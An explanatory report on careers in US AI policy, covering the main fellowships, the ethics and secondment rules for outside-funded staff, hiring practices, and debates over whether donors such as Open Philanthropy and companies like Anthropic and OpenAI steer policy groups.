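Far more people want to start a career in AI policy than have the experience to run a policy team. GovAI gets nearly 20,000 applications a year for its fellowships and accepts more than 100 people, but in summer 2026 it still had nobody to lead its US policy team. It called this its "largest constraint" in Washington.

Organisations mostly recruit former congressional and agency staff, researchers and engineers who have moved into policy, and people leaving policy fellowships. These fellowships are paid, fixed-term placements in a government office or think tank, and an outside nonprofit often funds them.

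### Former officials and engineers

Groups that lobby hire congressional aides largely for their contacts, but the law bars senior aides from lobbying some of those contacts for a year after they leave. Senior House aides may not lobby their former office or committee, and senior Senate aides may not lobby anyone in the Senate. During that year, they can still advise colleagues on whom to approach and how.

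Former agency officials know how departments carry out a policy. Yvette Bourcicot worked in national security and technology policy for more than two decades, most recently as a senior civilian official in the Army, before joining a fellowship at IAPS. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* says Bourcicot used the placement to help The Future Society support the implementation of state AI safety laws.

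Engineers usually understand the technology but not Congress. Severin Field was an AI engineer at Intel, then completed MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, before becoming a 2026 AI Policy Fellow at IAPS. Field's fellowship work included a report on democratic oversight of AI.

People who aren't ready to leave their jobs can start part-time. The Federation of American Scientists pays $5,000 for a five-month fellowship that takes about five hours a week. Each fellow writes a policy memo and a plan for promoting it. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in policy jobs, runs a Career Accelerator for people who have already decided to move into policy. It offers money and introductions for a transition of 3 to 12 months, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*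 (2026).

In 2025, Horizon capped these grants at $50,000. They could fund work at a think tank, but not lobbying, campaigning or work at 501(c)(4) groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation. Lobbying groups therefore have to find more of their own recruits, which may help explain why they pay so much for people from Capitol Hill.

### The main fellowships

Horizon's main programme places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon's job advert *Senior Program Associate* reports that more than 80 fellows had taken up full-time placements since 2022, and that Horizon was preparing another 35 in 2026. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints the call for the 2027 class, which asks applicants to know their technology but doesn't require policy experience.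 Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of work experience, can only go to think tanks.

The process is slow. Most people who applied by August 2026 will start work in summer 2027, and by then there will be new committee chairs and probably new AI models. Horizon also has an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends experienced people to executive branch offices as soon as possible. A notice on Opportunity Desk encourages former government staff to apply.

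TechCongress places people only in Congress. *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (Khan, 2026) reports that TechCongress has placed nearly 140 technologists there since 2015, and describes the experience as "a master's in Congress". Its fellows have included journalists, geneticists and economists as well as engineers. TechCongress (2025) hoped to recruit 20 people for 2026 but placed 15. The shortfall could equally be due to a lack of money or a lack of good candidates.

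GovAI and IAPS run shorter programmes built around a project. In GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, fellows spend two weeks exploring the field, then choose a research question with a supervisor. IAPS also has an applied track for people who would rather organise a workshop, review draft legislation or help assess grant applications. More than half of IAPS's last class extended their stay by 4 to 12 weeks, so three months may be too short for many projects or job searches.

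RAND's fellows can stay much longer. They work on technology and security and may spend up to one day a week on projects for RAND's clients. They must be able to get a government security clearance, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*. The board lists jobs for people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good. RAND also hires researchers for fixed terms. Its *AI Policy Resident* (2026) offers $110,900 to $183,300 a year.

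The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, trains conservatives, most of whom already have policy jobs. Fellows attend a weekly lunch or dinner session and a weekend retreat, and write a two-page memo. The foundation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* lists 38 fellows and alumni, 15 of whom work in Congress. Three of those work for the Senate Commerce Committee, including its general counsel. Many probably had these jobs before they joined, so the list is better evidence of the foundation's reach than of its help in finding people work. The winter 2027 programme has the same format but is called the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, in line with the administration's new term for AI.

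| Programme | Length | Pay | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 6 months for junior fellows, 12 for others; possible second term | $78,000, $130,000 or at least $190,000 a year, depending on level | 35 in 2026 |
| TechCongress | 10 or 12 months | $78,000 or $100,600 a year | 15 in January 2026 |
| GovAI (Washington) | 3 months | $21,000 in total | Over 100 a year across GovAI's fellowships |
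| IAPS | 3 months | $18,000 or $24,000 in total, plus $3,000 in Washington or London | Up to 45 in spring 2027 |
| RAND | Usually 6 months, renewable for up to 3 years | $40,000–200,000 | Not stated |
| Foundation for American Innovation | 8 weeks, part-time | Up to $1,500 in total | 20 in summer 2026 |
| Federation of American Scientists | 5 months, part-time | $5,000 in total | Not stated |

GovAI's figures imply that about one application in 200 succeeds. A person's chance may be better, because one person can apply more than once. TechCongress was much less well known when it began. According to TechCongress' *Selections*, 213 people applied for its first class in 2015, more than three-quarters of them in the final days.

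### How an outside nonprofit pays someone to work in Congress

House rules normally stop private groups from paying for a member's official work, and free labour counts as a form of payment. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) allows an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and don't give special interests an undue advantage. A fellow usually reaches a congressional office in four steps:

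1. **Training.** Horizon teaches its fellows part-time and online from January to March, then brings them to Washington for a weekend. TechCongress runs a three-week orientation on subjects such as floor procedure and oversight letters, with visits to companies, universities and civil society groups.
2. **Matching.** The fellow decides which offices to approach, and the nonprofit arranges introductions. Most Horizon fellows get several offers. A member of Congress may choose among the fellows but may not raise money for a programme that places them in the member's own office.
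3. **Paperwork.** The sponsor should be willing to confirm its role in writing. TechCongress also makes its fellows sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, as TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* explains.
4. **Work.** The office directs the fellow while the nonprofit pays the salary or stipend. In its 2027 advert, TechCongress (2026) lists duties such as writing legislation and preparing hearings, with the fellow reporting to a senior aide.

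The next TechCongress fellows start in January 2027 and will look for congressional offices to work in during their fourth to sixth weeks. The new Democratic committee chairs may welcome a technologist they don't have to pay.

The main ethics rule restricts what a fellow works on. The House manual gives the example of a scientist who stays on a drug company's payroll while working for the Science Committee. The committee may accept the scientist's help, but not on legislation that would directly benefit the company. Senate rules bar fellows from working on "issues related to the interest of the individual company or industry" that pays for them, as quoted in POGO's *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*.

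These rules are easier to apply to a drug company than to a nonprofit. A Horizon fellow should clearly stay away from a bill that would fund Horizon. But a bill on testing frontier models wouldn't bring Horizon any money, even if some of its donors want it to pass. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports critics' claim that the placements buy influence for those donors.

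The House manual does not prohibit fellows from talking to their sponsors, and TechCongress expects its fellows to write about their experience and represent the programme at events. But criminal law bars paid fellows from representing anyone, including a sponsor, before a federal agency. Some programmes add their own limits. TechCongress, for example, takes no corporate money, gets no more than 20% of its budget from any one funder, and says that funders have no influence over who becomes a fellow or where fellows work.

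The Senate requires much more disclosure than the House. The *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires supervisors to report any outside-paid worker who stays longer than four weeks. They must file a report when the person starts, at the end of each quarter and when the person leaves, stating who is paying and how much. The Senate Ethics Committee (2021) also required highly paid fellows to disclose their own finances. The threshold that year was $132,552, and a Horizon senior fellow on $190,000 would exceed it even if it had since risen by 40%.

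The House does not require fellows or their supervisors to report outside pay, as POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* points out. According to the House manual, nobody can technically enforce House rules against people who aren't House employees. The member may have to answer for a fellow's mistakes, which gives the office a reason to supervise the fellow closely.

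### How a nonprofit lends someone to an agency

Federal agencies can borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement* explains that the act lets an agency bring in an outside expert for up to two years without the usual federal hiring process. The agency can extend the loan by two more years if all parties agree.

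Before a think tank can lend a researcher to CAISI, the agency must certify that the think tank is eligible. Under eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, one of a nonprofit's main functions must be to provide services such as research, advice or education to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. A think tank might meet that test, but a group that mainly lobbies probably wouldn't. RAND's federally funded research centres qualify separately.

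The researcher must also have worked for the think tank for at least 90 days in a career position, so the think tank can't hire someone and send them to CAISI the following week. The researcher, the think tank and the agency then sign an agreement covering the job's goals, supervision and pay. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost. The federal Office of Personnel Management's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* recommends that whichever side benefits more should pay more.

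While at CAISI, the researcher could lead a project but could not conduct employees' annual performance reviews. Conflict-of-interest law would bar the researcher from any matter in which the think tank had a financial interest, such as a contract. It would not necessarily stop the researcher from recommending a testing policy that the think tank also supported, because a shared opinion isn't a financial interest.

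The think tank could recall the researcher at any time, though it should give 30 days' notice where possible. If the researcher left the think tank, the loan would end immediately. OPM tells agencies not to use these loans to help people change careers or to offer borrowed staff permanent jobs. The Act is therefore an awkward fit for fellowships that aim to move people into government, and works better for an established researcher who plans to return to the think tank.

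### Applying for a permanent job

IAPS chose its policy director in five stages: a written application, an interview with senior leaders, a skills or strategy assessment, a panel interview and reference checks. It asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on the written application. Although the job depends heavily on personal connections, IAPS refused requests to meet the people doing the hiring, which limits the advantage of knowing someone there.

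Other groups hire in much the same order. The Future Society gives candidates for senior associate a paid three-hour work test after two interviews, and only those who do well meet the executive director. Future Matters, a nonprofit that coordinates AI governance groups, asks for answers of 150 to 200 words instead of a cover letter. Its *Senior Strategist, AI Governance Field Coordination* (2026) lists a paid task between the first interview and one with the managing director. GovAI also pays for its work tests, which makes it easier for people with jobs or children to take part.

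A work test gives the employer a sample of what the candidate would produce. A candidate for a research job might have to summarise a long technical paper in one page for a congressional aide, while a candidate for director might have to choose which of three bills deserves the team's time and explain why. The employer can then judge writing and reasoning without relying on a degree or a former job title.

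Research on hiring supports these tests, but less strongly than it once did. In an influential 1998 review, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between work-test scores and later job performance at 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues corrected for a statistical problem in the earlier research and got 0.33. With a correlation of 0.33, a candidate who scores in the top half on the test has about a 61% chance of performing in the top half at work, compared with 50% for someone picked at random.

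Sackett and his colleagues found a correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale, and 0.31 for general reasoning tests. GovAI includes a 20-minute abstract reasoning test in its fellowship applications, which costs little to give to thousands of people. These figures don't come from AI policy jobs, where good performance is hard to define, partly because a bill can die in committee even when a director does everything well.

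AI has made take-home tests harder to interpret, because a language model can write a competent policy memo in minutes. Khan says TechCongress doesn't discourage applicants from using AI, but its selectors notice when people rely on it for personal questions. An employer could ask candidates to defend their memo in a live interview to check whether they understand it.

TechCongress also hides applicants' names in the first round. According to TechCongress' *Selection Timeline*, reviewers score each application for motivation, qualifications and the ability to explain technology to people who don't work in it. Interviewers later learn who the candidates are.

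### Which jobs are hard to fill

Job adverts are imperfect evidence of a shortage, since a growing organisation also has many vacancies. In July 2026 the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed four Washington policy jobs at Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, including a congressional policy lead. The adverts were a day old, so they show only that Palisade was expanding. A job for a US national-security specialist at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had been listed for four months. This is stronger evidence of a shortage, although some employers leave adverts up while they interview.

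The clearest shortage is of senior people who know both Washington and AI. Someone qualified to be GovAI's head of US policy could also work for a company, a congressional committee or a funder. Fellowships help only slowly, because a person who finishes one in 2027 won't have ten years' experience until the late 2030s. Horizon's new senior level, for people with about 12 or more years of experience, avoids some of that wait by recruiting people who are already senior in another field.

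Some groups have also struggled to find conservatives. Researchers from the Foundation for American Innovation who mentor at MATS list "conservative / center-right AI talent development and rapid placement" among their projects in MATS's *FAI AI Team*. ControlAI gave priority to Republicans in an earlier job advert. Now that the midterms are over, a group that spent two years hiring Republicans will also want people who know the new Democratic chairs' staff.

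Technical skill is scarce partly because AI companies pay so much for it. FAS offers $110,000 to $135,000 for a *Senior Manager, AI Safety and Security Policy*, and prefers candidates with hands-on experience, such as building or deploying frontier systems. An engineer with that background could earn several times as much at an AI company, much of it in shares. The FAS job also lasts only a year unless more funding is found.

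Nonprofits find it easier to compete with Congress for staff. Most legislative assistants there earn well under $100,000, while a mid-level Horizon fellow gets $130,000, plus $17,000 towards benefits. The fellow may therefore earn much more than aides in the same office, and would often have to take a pay cut to stay permanently. TechCongress pays early-career fellows at a rate of $78,000 a year, which makes it easier for them to stay.

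### Where people go next

About a third of TechCongress fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks and other civil society organisations, and a third return to industry in jobs more focused on policy. Horizon says that more than 90% of its alumni moved into full-time roles in policy and government. This figure isn't comparable with the third of TechCongress fellows who stay in government, because it also covers people who work on policy outside government. TechCongress's figure might be just as high if it were counted the same way.

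People in the field move easily between sectors. Amanda El-Dakhakhni held policy and legal jobs in the Senate, a US attorney's office and the White House, then advised technology companies including Uber and the self-driving car company Cruise. El-Dakhakhni is now a director at IAPS and mentors its fellows. Mauricio Baker did contract work for OpenAI before researching AI policy at RAND. Thomas Lind moved from the national cyber director's office to OpenAI.

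Staff who move between government, AI companies and nonprofits spread knowledge. Former company staff know which safety tests are practical, and former Senate staff know which testing requirements could pass. These moves can also make people cautious, because a nonprofit researcher or official who hopes to join an AI company may hesitate to criticise it. Employment figures can't show how often this happens.

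### How career advisers judge these jobs

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, ranks AI governance and policy among its most highly recommended paths. It argues that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, that few people work on preventing one, and that governments can affect the outcome. It also tells readers to consider whether they would be good at the work.

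This is an argument about expected value, in which a small chance of affecting something very important can outweigh a near-certainty of doing modest good. The result depends on numbers nobody can measure well. Someone who thinks a policy job has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster will value it ten times as highly as someone who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000. A person who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe may prefer a job in housing or public health. The value of taking a job also depends on who would otherwise get it. If the second-best candidate is nearly as good, the person hired adds little by accepting, however important the post.

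The evidence on whether fellowships change careers is thin. When the charity evaluator Founders Pledge looked at Horizon, every fellow who had finished was still working in policy or public service, but it concluded in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that it was too early to be confident about the effect on their careers. All the fellows it interviewed said that Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service, but people who have just benefited from a programme tend to speak well of it, and many had applied because they already wanted to work in policy. Following the applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a better test. If most of them also found policy jobs within a couple of years, the fellowship would mainly have saved fellows time.

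## Do funders steer the organisations and people they pay for?

Outside donors pay for fellowships that place people in government, and in 2023 this started an argument about whether donors steer AI policy. Critics have since made similar accusations against AI companies and their investors.

A funder can affect what officials hear in three ways. It can fund groups that already agree with it (selection). A group can soften or drop a view because it fears losing a grant (trimming). Or the funder can tell the group what to say (instruction). A congressional aide reading the resulting briefing might not notice any difference between the three, but each would leave different evidence.

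### Open Philanthropy, Horizon and RAND

In October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Horizon ran the fellowship. Bordelon linked the fellows to a network that wanted Washington to focus on long-term risks, and reported critics' fears that this focus would distract Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner.

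The placements were well chosen if the aim was influence. The New American, a conservative magazine, quotes Politico's finding that Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. These senators were Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's main allies on AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

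Open Philanthropy incubated Horizon's fellowship and gave almost $3 million for its first class, but Horizon co-founder Remco Zwetsloot said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that the relationship was "really hands-off". Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to obtain a particular policy. Fellows and their host offices decide what to work on. Some fellows worked on present harms, with one project on auditing AI tools for equity.

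The *Washington Examiner* later counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority for advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour tight controls on chip exports, but so do many Republicans worried about China. Banks's office didn't say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. A person close to Horizon told the *Examiner* that some fellows were sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism.

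Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest and described it as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That description doesn't fit Horizon well, because Horizon says it accepts no corporate or government money, according to the fundraising website fundsforNGOs. Stretton's objection makes more sense if it is about donors with strong opinions on AI, some of whom also own shares in AI companies.

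The RAND case began in December 2023, when another Politico report said that RAND, which had taken Open Philanthropy money, had helped shape President Biden's order on AI, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter, reports that some RAND employees worried their employer was being used to promote effective altruists' ideas.

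In a September 2024 letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz cited Politico's report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for the executive order's section on safety standards and reporting by developers (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz also wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee about six weeks earlier.

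This is good evidence that RAND influenced the order, but much weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy influenced RAND. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, so Cruz was wrong to call it the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. There were personal ties to Anthropic, however. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* notes that Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Matheny was one of the first trustees of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, but he left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Cruz's letter still listed him as a trustee.

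A RAND spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions, and described its job as researching important subjects and sharing the results. Open Philanthropy later gave $2.5 million for Matheny to spend as he chose, explaining in *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024) that it had been "impressed with Matheny's past work" in government and at a think tank. Open Philanthropy would probably have attached more conditions if it had wanted to dictate RAND's findings, although a funder that already trusted Matheny's judgment wouldn't have needed any.

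Washington has changed a lot since these reports. In 2024 Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described lawmakers becoming more sceptical of catastrophic risk after months of lobbying by IBM and its allies. Jay Obernolte called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path". Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so RAND's contribution to it lasted less than fifteen months. Yet by July 2026 Obernolte was sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which includes a power to suspend dangerous models.

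### Do AI safety groups serve Anthropic?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said hurt startups.

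Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge and presented Anthropic's position as close to Vice President JD Vance's, according to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025). Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks repeated the accusation on a podcast in August 2026, after leaving his White House post.

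The claim about startups is doubtful because proposals such as the Great American AI Act put their main duties on developers with very large revenues.

Other critics have extended the charge to nonprofits. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI. "Allies" can mean the company, its executives, its investors or people who used to work with them, and some of these links are stronger than others.

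| Money | Who gave it | Connection to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million to Public First Action | Anthropic | A gift from the company |
| $1 million to the Public First super PAC | Dario Amodei | A personal gift from its chief executive |
| Grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Horizon and RAND | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna, through Open Philanthropy | Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 |
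| Support for the Center for AI Policy | Jaan Tallinn | Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round |
| Grants to Encode | Foundations linked to the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, among others | None shown |
| The Secure AI Project's budget | Not disclosed | None shown; two of its leaders came from Open Philanthropy |

Only the first row shows money from a company. That money is also the most closely tied to a Washington policy group, because Brad Carson runs both Public First Action and Americans for Responsible Innovation, though the two are legally separate. The links through investors are real but indirect. Moskovitz and his colleagues were funding work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, so he can't have started because of his shares in the company.

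Encode and the Secure AI Project defended their independence to the Washington Examiner. Encode's co-executive director, Adam Billen, called the group a nonpartisan nonprofit that works with both parties. The Secure AI Project said public support for AI safeguards probably explains why so many legislators approach it. That may be true, but the Secure AI Project could answer the question about Anthropic more directly by naming its donors.

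Some money also goes to people who shape public opinion. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* describes the Tarbell Center, which pays journalists' salaries at newsrooms and gets some of its funding from the Future of Life Institute. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said fellows and their newsrooms have "complete autonomy". The institute wants to prohibit the superintelligence that AI companies are trying to build, which makes it an odd ally for Anthropic.

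Another target is Humans First, a campaign that recruited more than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, to ask that the most powerful models require government approval. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, effective altruists were involved in its origins, and some Trump allies suspect it is "astroturf", a campaign that looks grassroots but hides wealthy backers. Hidden backing would matter to a voter deciding whom to trust, but it wouldn't show that Bannon had changed his mind for money.

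Critics sometimes inflate the sums. According to a newspaper's account of a Bull Moose Project report, donors around Coefficient Giving have spent $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the account and calls it deceptive. Coefficient's AI commitments for 2024 and 2025 total less than a tenth of the $5.9 billion, so most of the money probably went to other causes, such as global health.

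The groups' actions are a better test of donor influence than their donors' connections. In October 2026, Encode's general counsel and other safety advocates publicly attacked Anthropic's draft bill, which groups working for the company would have been very unlikely to do. But they could still favour Anthropic less visibly, for example by asking for rules that it already follows. A nonprofit that relies on gifts from Anthropic's staff and founders might also hesitate to support a law that would reduce the value of the company's shares.

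### Company money, expertise and jobs

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the most useful study of industry influence on American AI policy. The team held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with US think tanks, advocates and grantmakers, and four with European experts. The team did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

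The researchers showed each interviewee a list of ways in which companies can influence policy, and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would help China win a race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university research that suits the company |
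| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to well-known executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsoring articles and events |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none, whereas Sacks worries about strict rules that protect large companies. Only three interviews covered using regulation to limit competition. One economist said barriers to entry make little difference when a training run already costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer thought large companies could benefit by getting their existing practices written into law and making rivals pay to match them.

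The former staffer also said that companies tend to support academics who sincerely agree with them, "rather than paying them to change their view". This kind of selection requires no secret agreement. People in three interviews suggested that something similar could happen with think tanks.

Expertise gives companies another advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, argues that hasty regulation can itself lead to regulatory capture, because legislators who don't understand a technology turn to the companies that do. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies also control much of the data that outside scientists need to study their products, and fund much of the research.

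The prospect of a job can also influence people before anyone offers them one. One interviewee recalled that a top aide to Schumer had joined Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. This may have been a coincidence, and interviewees disagreed about how much such moves mattered. One expected more of them once AI laws exist, because companies will value people who helped write the first rules.

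The study counted how many interviews named each channel, but did not measure how often companies use it or whether it works. Its 17 interviewees were chosen for their expertise, not at random. Wei and colleagues examined only corporate influence, so they could not test whether philanthropic donors steer groups like their own. That gap matters for the RAND controversy because the study came from RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which relies on gifts. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records $6 million for that centre.

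Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed in a newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They sorted possible methods of capture into 27 kinds and found 249 examples in 100 news articles. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and attempts to get around existing laws. Companies most often justified their behaviour by saying that regulation stifles innovation.

Birhane and colleagues call capture an "emergency", but say they did not measure its extent. Their count depends on what journalists chose to cover, and it includes arguments that an independent free-market economist might sincerely make. Wei and colleagues define capture more narrowly, as influence that leads to a policy that harms the public interest, which excludes unsuccessful lobbying campaigns.

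### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A company can also put pressure on groups it doesn't fund. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI. California was then considering SB 53, a frontier AI bill that Encode supported. According to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, OpenAI asked for all of Calvin's private communications about the bill. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, which had three full-time employees.

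At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the company's restructuring.

OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its court case against Elon Musk, a co-founder who had become a competitor. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. Kwon also said that using a sheriff to serve subpoenas was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, as The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of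 pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports.

Encode's brief gave OpenAI a reasonable basis for asking whether Musk funded Encode. It's harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill. OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great". Encode said Musk did not fund it and refused to hand over any documents. OpenAI had not responded by 10 October.

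The subpoenas did not silence Encode. Calvin didn't speak publicly until the governor had signed SB 53, but he said the delay was to keep attention on the bill. A group with less legal expertise might have decided that criticising OpenAI wasn't worth the trouble, and outsiders would probably never hear about it.

### Does catastrophic risk crowd out present harms?

Civil-rights researchers have long complained that donors worried about extinction draw attention away from people AI already harms, through biased hiring tools or police surveillance. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that the focus on text and image generation leads people to ignore policing and military uses, but blamed companies for this.

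The Humanity AI coalition's pledge for work on democracy, workers and culture averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient committed to AI in 2025. But the gap doesn't show that one has displaced the other. Moskovitz's grants crowd out civil-rights work only if he would otherwise have funded it, or if other donors give less because of him. Foundations with different priorities are still giving. The MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* describes grants for auditing AI systems and holding their developers accountable.

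Congress's attention is harder to expand than philanthropy, because a committee can hold only so many hearings. Zwetsloot replies that Horizon doesn't choose its fellows' subjects. Safety groups can also point out that, in the fights over state AI laws, they defended laws on present harms alongside unions and civil-rights groups. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that unions and a conservative think tank signed a declaration with safety advocates calling for accountability for AI companies. Many of these allies don't share the fear that AI could cause human extinction.

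But the coalition could easily agree on keeping state laws, because nobody had to give anything up. The Great American AI Act was closer to a real test, because it would have traded some of those laws for federal rules on catastrophic risk. Two safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, still opposed preemption, which counts against the complaint. A more tempting offer might divide the coalition, though.

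### Which kinds of influence have critics shown?

To show selection, a critic needs evidence of why the funder made a grant and what the recipient believed before receiving it. Open Philanthropy supplied much of this evidence when it explained why it trusted Matheny. Funders also select by refusing grants. *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, an online discussion, relays a claim by Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Elmore says many effective altruist institutions won't fund public campaigns for a pause because these could reduce the institutions' influence.

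Funders can change what Congress hears by choosing whom to pay, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 30% of AI experts favour licensing frontier models, and a funder pays for 20 Washington jobs and gives them all to experts who favour it. An aide then talks to those 20 and to ten other experts, three of whom favour licensing. The aide hears support from 23 of 30 people, or 77%, and may take it for a consensus.

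Trimming views to suit a funder would show up in drafts that a group rewrote after the funder objected, or in a position that shifted around the time of a grant. The worries of RAND's staff are a reason to look for this, but no such draft has come to light. That isn't very reassuring, because a researcher who quietly avoids a subject leaves no record of doing so.

A funder's instructions could appear in emails or grant agreements. Funders do set conditions on spending, as Anthropic did when it barred Public First Action from using its donations on elections, but that is different from telling a group what to conclude. Cruz was looking for improper influence at RAND and invited whistleblowers to contact him, yet his letter cites no instance of a donor telling RAND what to recommend.

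### Safeguards

Donor disclosure lets officials and journalists ask better questions, but it often doesn't identify the original donor. Grantable, a grants database, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave $11.8 million of this, or 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage accounts for donors whose names needn't appear in the filings. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would be enough.

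Some organisations refuse money from certain sources. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, accepts no corporate funding. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, takes company gifts under its published *Fundraising Policy*. A ban on corporate gifts is easy to check, but it doesn't cover personal donations from a company's shareholders.

Recusal works best when the conflict is specific, as it was when Matheny left Anthropic's trust. It isn't practical for people to recuse themselves from every subject on which a donor has an opinion, because a fellow who knows about AI would then have no work to do.

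Varied funding gives a group more freedom to offend any one donor. TechCongress limits each funder to 20% of its funding, well below the share Horizon has recently received from a single funder. But if a group's five funders talk to one another and share an outlook, it could still lose all of them over one report. Varied funding also does little about selection. Officials can partly correct for that by asking who pays the experts they meet and then calling someone with different donors.

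## How can their influence be measured?

A donor's wishes matter to the public only if groups funded by that donor can change what the government does. Finding out whether a group has done so requires knowing what officials would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

Influence is especially hard to measure when many groups push the same way. Suppose two groups brief an undecided senator, and either briefing alone would have won the senator's vote. The senator would have voted the same way if one group had stayed at home, so neither group made the difference by itself. Encode's claim to have helped block preemption is hard to test for this reason, since hundreds of other organisations also opposed preemption.

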